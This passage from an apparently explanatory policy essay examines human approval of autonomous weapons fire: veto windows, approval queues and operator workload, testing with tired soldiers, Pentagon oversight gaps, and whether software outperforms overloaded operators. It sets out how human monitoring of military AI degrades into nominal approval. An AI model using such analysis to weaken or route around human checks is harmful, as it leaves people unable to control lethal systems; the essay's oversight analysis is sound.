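To veto a shot, the operator must also notice that it is coming. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, participants had 30 seconds to stop a drone from firing, while problems they overlooked went unaddressed for 264 seconds on average. Although these delays involved problems other than vetoes, they suggest that a 30-second window offers little protection when the operator's attention is elsewhere.

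A human veto makes more sense against an incoming missile, which leaves only seconds to act and may kill everyone on board if the system waits for approval. The directive waives senior review for this kind of use, but it can still endanger friendly aircraft, as the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 showed.

The Pentagon appears to be moving towards human veto more generally. Its revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, envisions systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas humans initiate them now. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that, according to the document, the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Under heavy workload, monitoring is the arrangement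 most likely to leave that human present but not checking what the AI does.

### Conditions for a useful approval

A soldier who approves a robot's fire needs enough time to see who the target is. When Kerick and Allender shortened the time their targets stayed up, friendly-fire errors rose nearly fivefold. Unlike a rifleman, a robot can record a figure and show the picture again, and it can wait longer because no soldier's life depends on its firing first. Designers could keep the approve button inactive for the first few seconds so that soldiers don't approve requests without reading them, but every added second also lengthens the queue. To keep a soldier's busy time under the 70% limit from the fan-out research, a soldier whose checks take 18 seconds should receive a request no more often than every 26 seconds.

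An approval also goes out of date. A person walking at a normal pace covers about 250 metres in 180 seconds, so by the time the soldier answers, somebody else may be standing in the doorway. The robot should show the soldier a live view of the target until the soldier decides, and cancel the request if it has lost track of that person.

A soldier who is in a firefight should not also have to approve a robot's fire. If the soldier in the queue example spends half of the time watching the street, a 12-second check takes 24 seconds. That is longer than the gap between requests, so the queue keeps growing. The experiments also support separating the two jobs. Joyner's students found fewer gunnery targets while running a robot, and frightened police officers shot more people who were surrendering. The Army's Wingman crews gave the robot's gunner a separate post, but a squad on foot may have nobody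 free. If so, the robot has to hold its fire during the fight, when the squad most wants its help, and a commander may prefer to use it only for scouting.

If the soldier doesn't answer, the robot should not fire. The soldier may be busy, wounded or out of contact, as drone operators at Fort Irwin sometimes were. The directive already has a similar requirement that a weapon must stop or ask the operator again if it can't complete an attack as intended. Holding fire leads to more missed threats, as the approval row in the table shows.

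Software should send fewer requests and sort them better. In the queue example, a request every 45 seconds instead of every 20 would let the soldier spend 18 seconds on each and still answer in 30 seconds on average. But as the software gets better at leaving out harmless people, enemies make up a larger share of the remaining requests. A high share of enemies made the students in Wilson and colleagues' study more likely to shoot each friend they met. A soldier who has correctly approved 20 requests in a row may approve the next one out of habit. Trainers could mix in pictures of friendly soldiers to keep operators alert, but each picture would also take time to check.

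The display should mark people whom the robot must spare as well as its targets. Students in Chen's study noticed fewer civilians when alerts pointed out only enemies, while Kogler's aid, which identified friends, cut friendly fire without making soldiers miss more enemies. Civilians carry no transponders, so the software would have to find them in camera images. It would miss some, so the display must not suggest that anyone without a mark is an enemy.

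### Testing with tired, busy soldiers

The directive requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. Before fielding an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, officials must also verify that its controls, training and procedures have allowed operators to exercise appropriate judgment in demonstrations. The directive doesn't specify what state the operators should be in. The Pentagon could fill that gap without new law by requiring demonstrations with soldiers who are short of sleep, have a radio to answer and receive approval requests at the rate expected in combat.

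Such a test has to count friendly-fire errors, because soldiers' own ratings of the workload aren't enough. Head and colleagues' infantrymen fired at more no-shoot targets after long mental work, yet they rated the shooting as no more demanding. The test should also include some wrong requests to fire, without warning the soldiers which ones are wrong. It should report missed threats and response times too, since a unit could otherwise pass by refusing every request.

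A test needs many friendly targets to measure a low error rate. If 12 soldiers each see five friends and fire at none, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 friends without a single error. To detect a doubling from 2% when rested to 4% when tired, a test needs roughly 1,100 requests involving friends in each condition. This is feasible with 30 soldiers. If they get a request every 20 seconds and half involve friends, each soldier needs about 25 minutes per condition. If only one request in ten involved a friend, as might happen with good software in a firefight, each condition would take about two hours, long enough to tire soldiers in the rested condition.

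It is unclear who in the Pentagon would insist on this. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor it continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Pentagon's responsible-AI division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of 64 planned measures remained incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A soldier with 20 requests waiting has little chance to recognise when leaving a decision to a machine may be inappropriate, though Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University,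 told Military Times that soldiers need to do so.

### Would good software be safer than an overloaded person?

Some evidence suggests that a person under load makes fire less safe than good software would. In the simple model Kaza and colleagues used, an operator with 15 objects to classify in two minutes recognises 75% of the hostile ones and mislabels 20% of the harmless ones. Their software's figures were 81% and 18%. The crew of the USS Vincennes misread correct data from their ship's combat system and shot down an airliner. Software doesn't get tired or frightened, and a robot that waits for a slow answer may leave friendly soldiers exposed to an enemy it could have stopped.

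The radar figures are weak support for this argument. The model's rates matched the measured ones only to within 10 percentage points, more than the gap between the operator and the software. Many of the errors counted as the operator's came from the computer, which labelled unfinished objects at random. The researchers also deliberately gave the software cruder rules than the operator's, so the load at which the two perform equally well can't be applied to modern target recognition.

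The argument also depends on what the person is allowed to do. A soldier who can only accept or refuse the software's proposals can't add a friendly-fire error. Refusing a proposal can prevent a wrong shot, but it can also let a threat through. A person makes wrong shots more likely when they replace the software's decision with their own, as in the radar experiment, or fire on their own reading of the data, as the Vincennes crew did.

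Relying on human approval can also endanger residents indirectly, because designers who expect a soldier to reject false alarms may set the software's threshold low so that it misses few enemies. In the earlier example of a town, the low threshold gave 31 false alarms and the high one gave 5. Even a soldier who rejected 95% of the false alarms they looked at would have to read about 88% of the requests to keep the number of harmless people shot from exceeding the 5 that the high-threshold software would shoot by itself. An army that can't guarantee that much attention would protect residents better with stricter software and no human approval, though it would also miss more enemies.

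Defenders of human approval reply that somebody must answer for a wrong shot, and a robot can't. Under the directive, people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. But a soldier who approves a request without reading it has made the decision in name only. Responsibility would fit better with the commander who decided how many robots that soldier would oversee. Armies are still developing the relevant procedures. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, offers units five draft procedures because formal doctrine doesn't yet provide any.

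The law protects people who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, and it requires attackers to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. These judgments depend on context that a target detector may not capture. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that directly target people, as A News reports, and the Pentagon acknowledges in its revised doctrine that relying exclusively on AI poses serious moral and legal dilemmas. But legal judgments take time, so the legal argument supports human approval only if the operator's workload is limited. An operator who presses a button after two seconds has not weighed civilian harm against military gain.

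Unfamiliar situations are the strongest reason to keep a person in the decision. Adm. Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, can imagine AI choosing what to hit, but said that people must first have confidence that it will "deliver violence only where we intend", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Tests can justify that confidence only for conditions similar to those tested. The directive therefore requires a new senior review when the algorithms, environment, intended targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. But enemy fighters can change their clothing before officials can hold a review. Robots with the same software will also all make the same mistake, whereas soldiers tend to make different ones.

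A person may notice that something in a scene doesn't fit, for example that men carrying long tubes are putting up a tent. But strange scenes take longer than 12 seconds to understand, so an overloaded soldier will handle them worst. The soldier therefore needs a third button that sets a case aside while the robot holds its fire and keeps watching. Load-dependent referral doesn't solve this problem, because it sends a person the cases that the software classifies with low confidence. In an unfamiliar town, the software may classify a tent pole as a rocket launcher with 99% confidence and so not refer the case.
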